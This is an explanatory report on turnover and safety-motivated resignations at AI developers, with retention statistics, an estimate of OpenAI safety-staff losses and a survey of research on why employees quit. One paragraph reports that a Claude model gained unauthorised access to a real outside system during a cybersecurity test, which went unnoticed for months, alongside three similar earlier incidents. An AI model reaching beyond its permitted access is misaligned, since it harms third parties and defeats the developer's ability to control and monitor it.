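# Staff retention and safety-relevant departures at AI developers

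## What is a safety-relevant departure?

A safety-relevant departure is an exit from an AI developer by someone who did safety work, gave safety as a reason for leaving, or both. An AI developer is a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies compete for the same researchers and engineers, and they also employ people to work out how the company's own models could do harm and to prevent it. Since 2024, a number of employees from safety teams and elsewhere have resigned with public warnings about where the technology is heading. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, at least four senior figures left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026. News reports tend to group such exits together, although a researcher who resigns in protest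 provides very different evidence from one who takes a better offer.

### What safety staff do

Safety staff are employees whose main work is alignment research, dangerous-capability testing, safeguards, or safety policy and reporting.

Alignment research aims to make a model behave as people intend. When Jan Leike, formerly OpenAI's head of alignment, joined Anthropic in May 2024, he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2024) that his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research. Scalable oversight means finding ways to check a model's work on tasks too long or difficult for a person to check alone. Researchers studying weak-to-strong generalisation ask whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model to behave well, since models may one day be more capable than the people supervising them. Automated alignment research means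 using AI models to do parts of the research.

Dangerous-capability testers assess whether a model could help someone do things like make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In a hacking test, they typically give the model a simulated network, tell it to break in, and record how far it gets.

Safeguards staff build defences against misuse and study how models can fail their users. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until he resigned in February 2026. According to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, his work there included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, research into why models flatter their users, and an early "safety case", a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some safeguards work concerns users' mental health. Andrea Vallone, who founded OpenAI's model policy team,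 spent her last year there working on how a model should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental-health trouble, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

Policy and reporting staff write the safety reports that a company publishes about its models. They also draft its safety framework, the published rules on which risks the developer tests for and what it must do when a result crosses a threshold. Companies began to publish these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more made the same promise later. METR (2025) counted twelve published frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's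 Preparedness Framework and a draft from xAI. Developers also revise their frameworks, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4. Because a company can change its rules this often, much depends on the people who run the tests and write up the results.

### Who counts

Leavers differ in the work they did and in the reasons they gave, and the two do not always go together.

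| | Gave safety as a reason | Gave no safety reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Did safety work** | Jan Leike, head of alignment at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 | Andrea Vallone, safety researcher at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic (reported January 2026) |
| **Did other work** | Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 | An engineer who builds data pipelines and takes a rival's higher offer |

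Everyone in the table except the engineer made a safety-relevant departure. Leike ran safety research at OpenAI and said on leaving that the company had put products ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Vallone did safety work for three years and then went to a competitor, where she reports to Leike. Coxon did not work on safety, but he left because he thought the companies were racing towards systems they could not control, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous quantities of text, images and code. A former colleague quoted in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* compared this to building a brain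 that somebody else then teaches to behave.

Real people fit the cells imperfectly. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* says he switched from pretraining to safety research a week before he resigned. If that is right, he was technically on the safety staff when he left, though one week after three years hardly changes what Anthropic lost. Vallone's cell is uncertain because her motive is unclear. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* lists her among people who had recently left OpenAI and connects several of those exits with disagreements over resources, but doesn't specify which exits. Motives are harder to establish than job titles because they are known only from what people choose to say, and people who leave may keep quiet out of tact or indifference, or because a contract forbids criticism.

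Which departures count as safety-relevant also depends on how broadly "safety" is defined. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT, because she feared that the company would come to exploit what users confide in it. Her objection to the product was ethical, but it counts as a safety objection only under a broad definition. A tally that includes every public complaint will be larger than one limited to severe risks such as weapons or loss of control. Motive can also be unclear. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in August 2026 and only later wrote that humanity might not survive the race to build machines smarter than people. He counts as departing safety staff whatever his motive, but it takes some guesswork to class him as someone who left over safety concerns.

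Some people who leave a company continue to work on safety elsewhere, as Leike, Vallone and Benton did after leaving OpenAI or Anthropic. Sharma, by contrast, said he would study poetry. Staff can also be worried and stay. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead safety teams at Anthropic, publicly agreed with parts of Coxon's warning and remained in their jobs.

### Turnover and retention

Turnover is the share of a workforce that leaves in a given period. A company that averages 1,000 employees and loses 150 in a year has an annual turnover of 15%. Turnover is voluntary when the employee chooses to leave and involuntary when the employer decides.

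It can be hard to tell from outside whether someone quit or was pushed out. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two co-founders of xAI, posted friendly farewells in February 2026, but Elon Musk, who runs the company, implied that he had pushed them out. The reason for a dismissal can also be disputed. Tech Brew relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026 over an allegation of sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT, but that does not establish why OpenAI fired her. Whatever the reason, her departure was involuntary, and it is safety-relevant because of her job.

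The retention rate is the share of a group of hires still employed after a stated time. If a company hired 100 people in January 2024 and 80 of them still work there in January 2026, its two-year retention rate is 80%, which corresponds to losing a little under 11% of the group each year. Turnover, by contrast, covers the whole workforce. In a fast-growing company, much of the workforce arrived only months ago and has had little time to leave, so the two figures can give different impressions of the same company.

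Neither figure shows who left. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees do safety work, and half of them quit in a year when 4% of the other employees do. The company loses 25 safety staff and 38 others, so its overall turnover is 6.3%, which looks healthy. A safety team can also disappear without any turnover. When OpenAI dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team in February 2026, the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, stayed on with the new title of "chief futurist".

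### Shares, vesting and tender offers

AI developers pay their staff partly in shares. Vesting is the schedule on which employees come to own their promised shares, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the rest. On a schedule common in American technology companies, a quarter of the shares vest at the end of the first year and the rest vest monthly over the next three years. An engineer promised 4,800 shares on those terms would leave with none after eleven months, 1,200 after twelve and 2,400 after two years.

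Anthropic's first wait is shorter. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that employees must stay six months before any shares vest. He left after four months, so he gave up his whole stake in Anthropic and has nothing to gain from talking up its value. He kept his equity in OpenAI, which he has criticised more harshly. Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety after years of service, presumably with their shares already vested. Giving up money is some evidence that a person means what he says, but not that his forecast is correct.

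Employees of a private company can't easily turn their shares into cash, because no stock exchange trades them. They usually sell through a tender offer, in which the company, or investors it has approved, offers to buy employees' shares at a fixed price within a set period. A stock-market listing would make such offers largely unnecessary. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a listing and that OpenAI was preparing its own. Vesting dates, tender offers and listings all give people a reason to stay until a certain day, and that reason is gone once the day passes, so a cluster of exits soon afterwards may have as much to do with money as with conviction.

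### How to read a correlation and a meta-analysis

Research on other workplaces offers firmer evidence about quitting than the few AI cases do, and most of that evidence consists of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things vary together. A correlation of 0 means they have no straight-line relation, and a correlation of 1 means they rise and fall together exactly along a straight line.

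Take a company of 1,000 people in which 15% quit in a year, and in which low satisfaction correlates with quitting at 0.2. Divide the staff into a less satisfied half and a more satisfied half. For an even split like this, the gap between the two halves' quit rates is twice the correlation multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the overall quit rate. Here that is 2 × 0.2 × √(0.15 × 0.85), or about 14 percentage points, centred on 15%. So about 22% of the less satisfied half quit, which is 110 people, and about 8% of the other half, which is 40. (The sum treats satisfaction as a simple either-or. If the 0.2 comes from a full questionnaire scale, the rates are nearer 21% and 9%.)

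In this company, the less satisfied people quit at nearly three times the rate of the rest, even though the correlation is only 0.2. Satisfaction is still a poor predictor of whether a particular person will leave, since 390 of the 500 less satisfied people stayed. The correlation also doesn't establish the cause. Dissatisfaction may make people quit, but someone who has already accepted another job may also start to rate the old one harshly, and a bad manager can cause both the low scores and the resignations.

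In a study of 100 people, chance alone can easily shift a correlation by 0.2 in either direction. A meta-analysis removes much of this noise by pooling the results of many earlier studies, usually giving larger samples more weight. Suppose three studies measure the correlation between satisfaction and quitting. One of 100 people finds 0.45, one of 400 finds 0.10, and one of 500 finds 0.23. The plain average is 0.26, but the average weighted by sample size is 0.20, because the highest correlation came from the smallest study. Pooling cannot correct a flaw that all the studies share, and if journals tend to publish only striking results, the pooled figure will be too high. An average taken from hospitals, shops and factories may also fit an AI developer badly, because many of its employees hold valuable unsold equity and rivals are constantly recruiting them.

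### Why it matters who leaves

A safety researcher's resignation is more than an ordinary personnel matter when the developer can't easily hire a replacement and people outside can't check the work for themselves. The supply of suitable people looks small, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Coxon and Benton were team-mates at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and three of the six members of that British team went on to work for AI developers. However, OpenAI hired Coxon through a six-month residency for researchers new to AI, so the skills can be learned, at least by people with a strong background in mathematics.

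Outsiders see little of what happens inside AI developers. In January 2026, one of Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test whose environment had a live internet connection by mistake. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) recounts that Anthropic found the incident only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported nothing else as serious. It conceded that it had been too confident in its earlier explanation of three similar incidents, that the models seemed to believe they were still inside a simulation. An outsider would have had little chance of finding the January incident or testing that explanation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, considered evidence only up to 3 June for its summer 2026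 index, so its grades did not reflect the January incident.

Former employees have seen more than any outside grader, so their accounts carry weight but still need careful reading. Coxon's resignation alarmed more people than any before it, yet he also said he did not believe Anthropic was currently cutting corners on safety. He feared that competition would push it to do so.

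## How many people leave AI developers, and where do they go?

Anthropic probably loses no more than about one in ten of its employees each year, and OpenAI between one in seven and one in five. These are rough estimates based on what employees post about their own careers. The evidence on safety staff is much thinner, and the best-known figure is one former employee's estimate for one company in 2024.

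### Hires per leaver

Zeki Data, a British data company, made a broad count in August 2026 and shared it with Fortune. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people at ten companies. Zeki counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", a title AI developers give to both researchers and engineers. It left out managers, executives, interns, and customer-facing and non-technical staff. Zeki may have undercounted, since some people post nothing about their jobs. Its definition probably leaves out many people who write safety policies and reports.

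Zeki's main measure is the number of people a company hires for each one who leaves. In 2025 that number was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. At Google DeepMind it fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki compiled the data weeks before that last quarter ended.

A high number of hires per leaver may reflect contented staff, but it can also result from fast hiring. Let L be the people who leave in a year and g the growth in headcount, both as shares of headcount at the start of the year. To grow by g after losing L, the company must hire g + L, so its hires per leaver are (g + L)/L, or 1 + g/L.

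A company's ratio of hires to departures depends on how fast it is growing as well as how well it keeps its staff. Zeki found that research and engineering headcount had grown since 2022 by about 27% a year at DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. If two companies each start the year with 100 people and lose 10, one growing by 27% hires 37 people, or 3.7 per departure, while one growing by 152% hires 162, or 16.2 per departure. The faster-growing company appears more than four times better at keeping people, even though employees were equally likely to leave either one.

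Data from start-ups outside AI show that the ratio of hires to departures can change greatly with the hiring climate. *Startup Hiring vs Departures by Industry in H1 2021 and 2025* (Walker, 2025) reports that financial-technology start-ups hired 4.2 people for each person who left in the first half of 2021, but by early 2025 start-ups in many industries were shrinking. A ratio of 4.2 during a hiring boom is therefore weak evidence of whether people liked working there.

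Rearranging the formula gives a rough exit rate of L = g/(R − 1), where R is the number of hires per leaver. For OpenAI, this is 97% divided by 4.7, or about 21% of opening headcount a year. For Anthropic, it is 152% divided by 21, or about 7%. Anthropic therefore seems to lose a much smaller share of its people than OpenAI, even after allowing for its faster growth. Turnover usually means leavers divided by average headcount, which is much larger than opening headcount in a company that doubles within the year. On that basis, the rates are about 14% for OpenAI and 4% for Anthropic.

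However, the ratios cover 2025, while the growth rates are averages since 2022. If OpenAI's staff grew by only 60% in 2025, its exit rate was about 13% of its headcount at the start of the year, not 21%.

The mismatch makes the calculation useless for DeepMind. Its average growth of 27% implies that 27% of staff leave each year at the 2026 ratio, but only about 2.5% at the 2023 ratio. The true change could be far smaller, because the ratio also falls when a company slows its hiring, even if no more people leave. The 2023 ratio of 12 may also be too high, because Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind in April of that year and Zeki may have counted the people who came from Brain as hires.

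DeepMind may have gained language-model and multimodal specialists over the past twelve months, although Nolan reports a net loss in those fields based on Zeki's data. These specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined, but DeepMind hires more people than it loses. At two hires per leaver, every 100 leavers would include about 19 of these specialists and the 200 people hired would include about 31, a net gain. The specialists DeepMind lost may well have been better than the ones it hired.

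### Two-year retention rates

Following a fixed group of hires avoids the growth problem, because later hiring doesn't affect how many of them remain. SignalFire (2025), a venture-capital firm that tracks careers through a database, did this for three AI developers and Meta. The table shows annual retention rates, calculated as the square root of SignalFire's two-year rates, which assumes that people leave at the same rate in both years. The last column shows exit rates calculated from Zeki's ratios.

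| Company | Still employed after two years | Equivalent annual loss | Annual exits worked out from hires per leaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | no usable estimate |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 21% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 20% | no growth rate to use |

SignalFire's 80% retention rate is the share of people hired at least two years earlier who were still at the company at the end of their second year. The report came out on 20 May 2025, so the latest hires it could count joined around May 2023. Press accounts disagree about whom SignalFire counted. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says they joined between 2021 and early 2023. That fits the end date, but SignalFire's report gives no starting date of 2021. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, gives 80% as the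 rate for employees "hired over the last two years", which cannot be right because someone hired six months ago has had no chance to stay for two years.

The rates therefore describe people who joined before most of today's employees did. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to its stock-market prospectus, as reported by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If the whole company grew at the 152% a year that Zeki found among researchers and engineers, it had about 240 employees in May 2023. In a group that size, the two-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is about five people, too few to show that either company was better at keeping staff.

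SignalFire relies on LinkedIn profiles, which employees write themselves and may be slow to update. Meta's AI division has no separate LinkedIn page, so Meta's rate covers all its employees and is a poor measure of retention among its AI researchers. The rates also do not separate resignations from dismissals.

A year later, SignalFire (2026) published a new edition of its report without retention rates for individual AI developers. It found that engineers at twelve large technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, were leaving at about 9% a year, compared with 13% for sales and design staff. The 9% rate covers all engineers, including people who have been there for a decade and may be settled, so it is a harsh standard for new hires. A fairer benchmark is the finding in SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) that just over 52% of engineers at major technology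 companies stayed four years, which implies a loss of about 15% a year. Anthropic and DeepMind retained their early hires at a somewhat higher rate than this, and OpenAI at a somewhat lower one.

SignalFire wrote in the same 2025 study that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were growing their engineering teams two to three times faster than they were losing people, which does not fit easily with the other figures. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) gives SignalFire's ratio for Meta as two engineers hired for each one who left, which is close to Zeki's ratio of 3. But Zeki's ratio for Anthropic is 22. If Anthropic had hired only three people for each one who left while growing by 152%, it would have lost 76% of its opening headcount in one year. That is very hard to reconcile with the finding that 80% of its earlier hires stayed for two years. SignalFire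 counted a different set of jobs over a different twelve months, but its ratio for Anthropic still looks much too low.

Zeki's ratios, which make DeepMind look about eleven times worse than Anthropic at retaining staff, may overstate the difference. SignalFire found that the two companies had almost the same retention among earlier hires. DeepMind's retention may have worsened since then, as a run of senior exits in the summer of 2026 suggests, but a small part of Zeki's own data points to a more ordinary rate of loss. Of 29 people named as authors on the 2021 paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, 13 have left the company. Fortune describes these losses as heavy, but over five years they come to about 11% a year, close to the rate for DeepMind's other hires in the table.

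### Where leavers go

Many go to a direct competitor. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the twelve months before Zeki's count, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Some leave to found companies. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three colleagues to start Discovery Loop.

Some of the best-known moves came in June 2026. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Within days, *Google poised to lose two more senior AI researchers to Anthropic* (Love, Mascarenhas and Metz) reported that Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel were about to follow Jumper. Earlier that week Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, had said at an event in Cannes that "we win our fair share of the top talent". His claim is compatible with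 Zeki's figures, which show that DeepMind was still hiring about two people for each one it lost.

In 2025, SignalFire had already found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1. Company size may explain part of the imbalance. If one company has four times as many engineers as another, and engineers at both are equally likely to switch, four will move to the smaller company for each one who moves to the larger. Fast growth adds to this, because a company that more than doubles every year has many more jobs to fill. SignalFire expected some imbalance, since Anthropic was the fashionable newcomer and DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving team. But 11 to 1 is a large enough gap that Anthropic's appeal probably accounts for some of it.

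Contracts can delay these moves by up to a year. DeepMind reportedly holds some AI researchers to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months, according to Nolan, and pays their normal salaries while they wait. A researcher who resigned in autumn 2025 might not start at a rival until autumn 2026, and until then their online profile may still list DeepMind as their employer. The destinations Zeki records may therefore partly reflect decisions people made up to a year earlier.

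Some people also come back. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, hired about 20 people from OpenAI for her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. In January 2026 three members of its founding team, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI. Another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had already gone to Meta (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). Shazeer left Google in 2021 to found a chatbot company and rejoined in 2024. Counting only departures overstates how many people an employer loses for good, because it includes those who later return.

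Where people go can matter as much for safety as the fact that they leave, since they may continue safety work elsewhere, as Leike and Benton did. The three most common destinations in Zeki's data are all AI developers, so at least 60% of the people who left DeepMind still work for one. That figure covers researchers and engineers of all kinds, and safety staff may choose differently.

### The estimate for OpenAI's safety staff

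In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April, told Fortune that nearly half of the company's AGI-safety staff had gone. These staff work to keep future artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems from causing a catastrophe. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that, by Kokotajlo's count, about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had done this work remained. About 14 (47%) had left, most of them during 2024.

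Kokotajlo was well placed to make the estimate because he had worked at OpenAI since 2022 and still had friends there doing safety research. Goldman also names ten people who left, including Leike, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the co-founder John Schulman. If all ten are among the 14 in Kokotajlo's estimate, Goldman has named most of that group.

But Kokotajlo, a critic of the company, was estimating from memory, and he gave round numbers and no full list. Small changes to both numbers change the result considerably. If the group had 27 members and 18 remained, a third had left. If it had 33 and 14 remained, 58% had. The result also depends on who belongs in the group. Kokotajlo was counting people concerned with future systems, and OpenAI had others working on the safety of its current models. Some of the people who stayed had moved to different teams after OpenAI dissolved its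 superalignment team, which Leike and Sutskever had led. They could continue similar work there, so a count of people leaving that team would have been higher than a count of people leaving the company.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate about risk, but did not confirm or correct the number.

Even the lowest estimate is high for OpenAI. The two-year retention rate implies that the company lost about 18% of its newer hires each year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about four people in the first eight months of 2024. Kokotajlo estimated that 14 left, and a more cautious estimate is nine out of 27. AGI-safety researchers were therefore probably leaving OpenAI much faster than their colleagues. However, people noticed this group because so many of its members had left, and a group chosen for that reason will tend to look worse than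 average. The figures also don't show why people left. Kokotajlo suspected that many of the others shared his view that OpenAI was unprepared for the systems it was building, but he said he could not speak for all of them.

His estimate is more than two years old and covers a single company. The Zeki and SignalFire figures do not separate safety researchers from other staff, so they cannot be used to update the estimate.

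### Why resignation letters cannot give a rate

Public resignations are easy to find, but counting them gives neither the total number of people who left nor the number who could have left. Both are needed to calculate a departure rate.

Most people who leave never publish anything. If 10% of the 20,900 people in Zeki's count leave their employer each year, that is about 2,090 a year, or 40 a week. At that rate, dozens of other people would have left quietly in the week of February 2026 when at least four senior exits made the news, and some of them may have had the same worries. If Anthropic lost 7% of its headcount at the start of the year and grew at Zeki's growth rate, about 150 people would have left it in the year to September 2026, including Coxon, who issued a warning.

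A growing workforce also produces more resignation letters, even when staff are no more worried than before. For example, a developer might have 100 safety staff, two of whom resign publicly in protest in a year, and two years later have 400, six of whom do so. Newspapers can truthfully report that protest resignations have tripled, although the share of safety staff who resigned in protest fell from 2% to 1.5%. The number of letters may also rise because earlier ones attracted attention and encouraged other people to write, or because reporters have started to look for them. Some of the writers, like Coxon for most of his career, did not work on safety, so their letters should not be counted in a rate for safety staff.

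The AlphaFold paper's author list suggests a better method. A researcher could take everyone who co-wrote a developer's safety papers in a given year and check where each person works two years later. This would miss staff who never publish, such as many who run dangerous-capability tests, but it would include people who left without making a public statement.

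## What does workplace research say makes people quit?

Workplace research suggests that people quit when they want to leave, have somewhere else to go and would give up little by going. A single event, such as a broken promise or a call from a rival employer, often starts them thinking about quitting. Much of the evidence comes from studies of accountants, nurses and bank staff, so not all of it applies as well to staff at AI developers.

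### Wanting to leave and being able to

In 1958 James March and Herbert Simon proposed that people leave a job when leaving is both desirable and easy. According to *One Hundred Years of Employee Turnover Theory and Research* (Hom, Lee and colleagues, 2017), their idea shaped most of the research that followed. Later researchers usually measured desirability by how dissatisfied people were, and ease by what other jobs they thought they could get. Hom and colleagues cite studies in which dissatisfaction and the intention to quit predicted exits more strongly when other jobs were easy to find.

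William Mobley broke the decision to quit into steps in 1977. In his account, an engineer who has grown unhappy with her job, for example, starts to think about quitting, then estimates whether a search would be worthwhile and what she would lose by leaving. If searching seems worth it, she looks for other jobs, assesses the ones she finds and compares them with her current one. If one of them is better, she decides to quit, and then she quits.

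Mobley and colleagues added in 1979 that people compare jobs by what they expect each to give them in future, weighted by how likely they are to get it. If the engineer has a 60% chance of a promotion worth an extra $100,000 a year, she should count it as $60,000. On money alone, a rival's offer of $50,000 more than her current salary would not tempt her, even if she finds her work dull today.

Tests contradicted the order of Mobley's steps, although researchers still use his concepts. Some people quit on impulse with no job lined up, and others look for offers just so they can bargain for a raise. Many leavers never search because an offer comes to them, which Hom and colleagues think is especially common in high-tech and professional firms. Dissatisfied people may also stay and either do less work or press for better conditions.

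Lyman Porter and colleagues pointed out in the 1970s that someone who quits is rejecting the organisation and not necessarily the work, which they may be able to do elsewhere. They therefore measured commitment to the organisation separately from job satisfaction, and commitment explains some exits that satisfaction does not. The distinction applies well to safety staff. Leike left OpenAI and carried on with alignment research at Anthropic, so OpenAI might not have foreseen his departure by asking how much he enjoyed the research.

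### Shocks and slow declines

Lee and Mitchell (1994), in *An Alternative Approach*, rejected the idea that quitting normally starts with dissatisfaction. They described four paths out of a job, three of which begin with a "shock", a jarring event that makes someone think about leaving. The shock can be welcome or unwelcome and can come from outside work. Examples include a pregnancy, an unexpected job offer and a boss's demand to break the law. A 1999 revision split the remaining path, a gradual one, in two. Morrell, Loan-Clarke and colleagues (2006), in *Mapping the decision to quit*, set out the resulting five paths, which appear below with plainer names and invented examples.

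| Path | How it starts | What the person does | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned exit | A shock triggers a plan the person already had | Leaves without looking at other jobs | A researcher always meant to return to university if offered a post, and gets one |
| Walk-out | A shock clashes with the person's values or goals | Leaves with no job lined up | The company drops a safety promise and a tester resigns that week |
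| Prompted move | A shock makes the present job look worse | Weighs up other jobs and leaves for one | A rival calls an engineer, who realises how little her own company lets her do |
| Slow exit | The job gradually stops suiting the person | Leaves with no job lined up | An exhausted manager resigns to rest |
| Slow move | The job gradually stops suiting the person | Searches and leaves for another job | A researcher tires of begging for computing time and applies elsewhere |

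Prior satisfaction makes no difference in a planned exit or a walk-out. The other three paths all involve dissatisfaction, though in a prompted move the shock may cause it.

The model's creators tested the 1999 version by surveying 229 American accountants who had left their jobs, and fitted 93% of them into one of its five paths. Morrell and colleagues, who had no part in creating the model, could place only 77% of 352 nurses who had left jobs in Britain's National Health Service. Much of the shortfall came from the questionnaire, which was poor at picking up private reasons. One nurse who enjoyed the job but moved away because "I missed the sea" answered that the job was fully compatible with their personal goals. Of 60 nurses whose scores showed no clash between the job and their values or goals, 41 described such a clash in their own words.

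Shocks may also be less common than the model's supporters think. Hom and colleagues conclude that shocks drive more exits than dissatisfaction does, but when Morrell's groups are added up, 156 of 352 nurses (44%) reported one. Morrell and colleagues did not ask about unsolicited job offers, because nurses rarely get them. At an AI developer, a survey that left out these offers would probably miss many shocks.

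Nurses who left after a shock took less time to decide than those who left after a slow decline, but once they had decided, they did not leave measurably sooner. Average satisfaction was almost the same in the two groups, at 2.71 and 2.64 respectively on a five-point scale, so it is hard to tell from a low score whether someone left after a shock or a long decline.

All these accounts come from people looking back. The nurses answered two to 14 months after leaving, and people may forget their reasons or tidy them up, as they may in a resignation letter. A survey of leavers also leaves out everyone who had the same shock and stayed, so it cannot show how much a shock raises the chance of quitting. Morrell and colleagues cite one study of 84 American accountants that included stayers. It found shocks more often in decisions to leave than in decisions to stay, but the sample was small and only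 14% of the people approached replied.

### What holds people in a job

In 2001, Terence Mitchell and colleagues asked why people stay in their jobs. Their answer, job embeddedness, has three parts. Links are a person's ties to other people and groups. Fit is how well the job and the place suit them. Sacrifice is what they would lose by leaving. Each part covers life outside work too, so a spouse's career or a child's school can keep someone in a job they dislike. Hom and colleagues report that embeddedness improves predictions of who will quit, even after researchers account for job satisfaction and other available jobs. It can also reduce the effect of a shock.

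Unvested shares are a clear case of sacrifice. Suppose an engineer has 2,400 unvested shares worth $200 each, which vest over the next two years. Leaving now would cost her $480,000, so a rival would have to add $240,000 a year to her salary for two years to leave her no worse off. If the share price doubled, the rival would have to add twice as much.

Links and fit probably do less to keep AI researchers at a particular company. Someone whose former colleagues work for a rival in the same city can change employers without losing friends or moving house. People can also be embedded in an occupation through professional contacts and years of training, and Hom and colleagues note that such people may leave an employer to practise their profession better elsewhere. An alignment researcher who is very unlikely to give up alignment research may still be quite likely to leave their employer.

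Some people who stay because of these ties would rather leave. Hom and colleagues call them "reluctant stayers". A retention rate such as Anthropic's 80% doesn't distinguish them from people who love their jobs.

### How well these factors predict quitting

*A Meta-Analysis of Antecedents and Correlates of Employee Turnover* (Griffeth, Hom and Gaertner, 2000) pooled earlier studies to compare how well a wide range of factors predict quitting. *Surveying the forest* (Rubenstein, Eberly and colleagues, 2017) returned to the question. Hom and colleagues cite both teams' work for the finding that the intention to quit is the best predictor of actually quitting. Knowing who intends to quit helps an employer forecast exits but not explain them, because someone who says she intends to leave has already made most of the decision.

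*Turnover Contagion* (Felps, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009) gives figures for two American companies, an operator of clubs and resorts and a Midwestern bank. Staff filled in a questionnaire, and the researchers recorded who quit over the next 18 months at the clubs and two years at the bank. The table shows how closely each answer correlated with quitting. A negative number means people who scored higher were less likely to quit.

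| Factor | Clubs and resorts (8,663 people) | Bank (234 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for another job in the past year | not measured | 0.45 |
| Commitment to the organisation | −0.19 | −0.26 |
| Job embeddedness | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.08 | −0.24 |
| Belief that other jobs are available | not measured | 0.07 |
| Age | −0.21 | −0.37 |

About 26% of the bank's staff quit within two years. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.45 means that about 41% of the half who had searched most would quit, against 10% of the other half. Satisfaction at the clubs was a much weaker predictor, with the same calculation giving exit rates of about 26% for the less satisfied half and 20% for the more satisfied half. In both companies, age alone predicted quitting better than satisfaction alone.

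The correlation of 0.07 between other available jobs and quitting is too small to distinguish from chance, which is a problem for March and Simon's theory. One explanation, which Hom and colleagues credit to Charles Hulin and co-workers, is that people leave when they have a real offer, whatever their general impression of the job market. A factor can also be necessary for quitting without predicting who quits. If every researcher at an AI developer had a standing offer from a rival, having an offer would not predict which of them left, even if nobody would have left without one.

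Pay and leadership matter too. Hom and colleagues describe early studies in which people who later left were less satisfied with their pay than those who stayed, and were more likely to see their leaders as authoritarian or inconsiderate. An AI researcher may compare her pay with a rival developer's latest offer, so she can become dissatisfied with it even if her employer changes nothing.

A single survey also can't show whether people are becoming more or less satisfied. In a 2012 study that Hom and colleagues describe, satisfaction at one point in time accounted for 5% of the variation in quitting. When the researchers included how satisfaction was changing, for individuals and for their work groups, the figure rose to 43%. The increase may be smaller in other workplaces, but changes in satisfaction plausibly matter there too. A team whose satisfaction has dropped from nine out of ten to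 seven may be more likely to lose people than one that has always scored six.

### Whether resignations spread

Felps and colleagues studied whether people are more likely to quit when their coworkers are looking for other jobs. They suspected that hearing about a coworker's interview, or seeing someone update a CV, makes leaving seem realistic. At the bank, they asked staff whether they had done any of ten job-search activities in the past year, such as sending out a CV or going to an interview, and averaged the answers for each of the 45 branches.

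People in branches where colleagues did more job-hunting were more likely to quit later, even after the researchers accounted for each person's own job-hunting. Where colleagues' job-hunting was one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) lower, a person's chance of quitting was 35% lower. Only 234 people gave usable answers, and 60 of them quit, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

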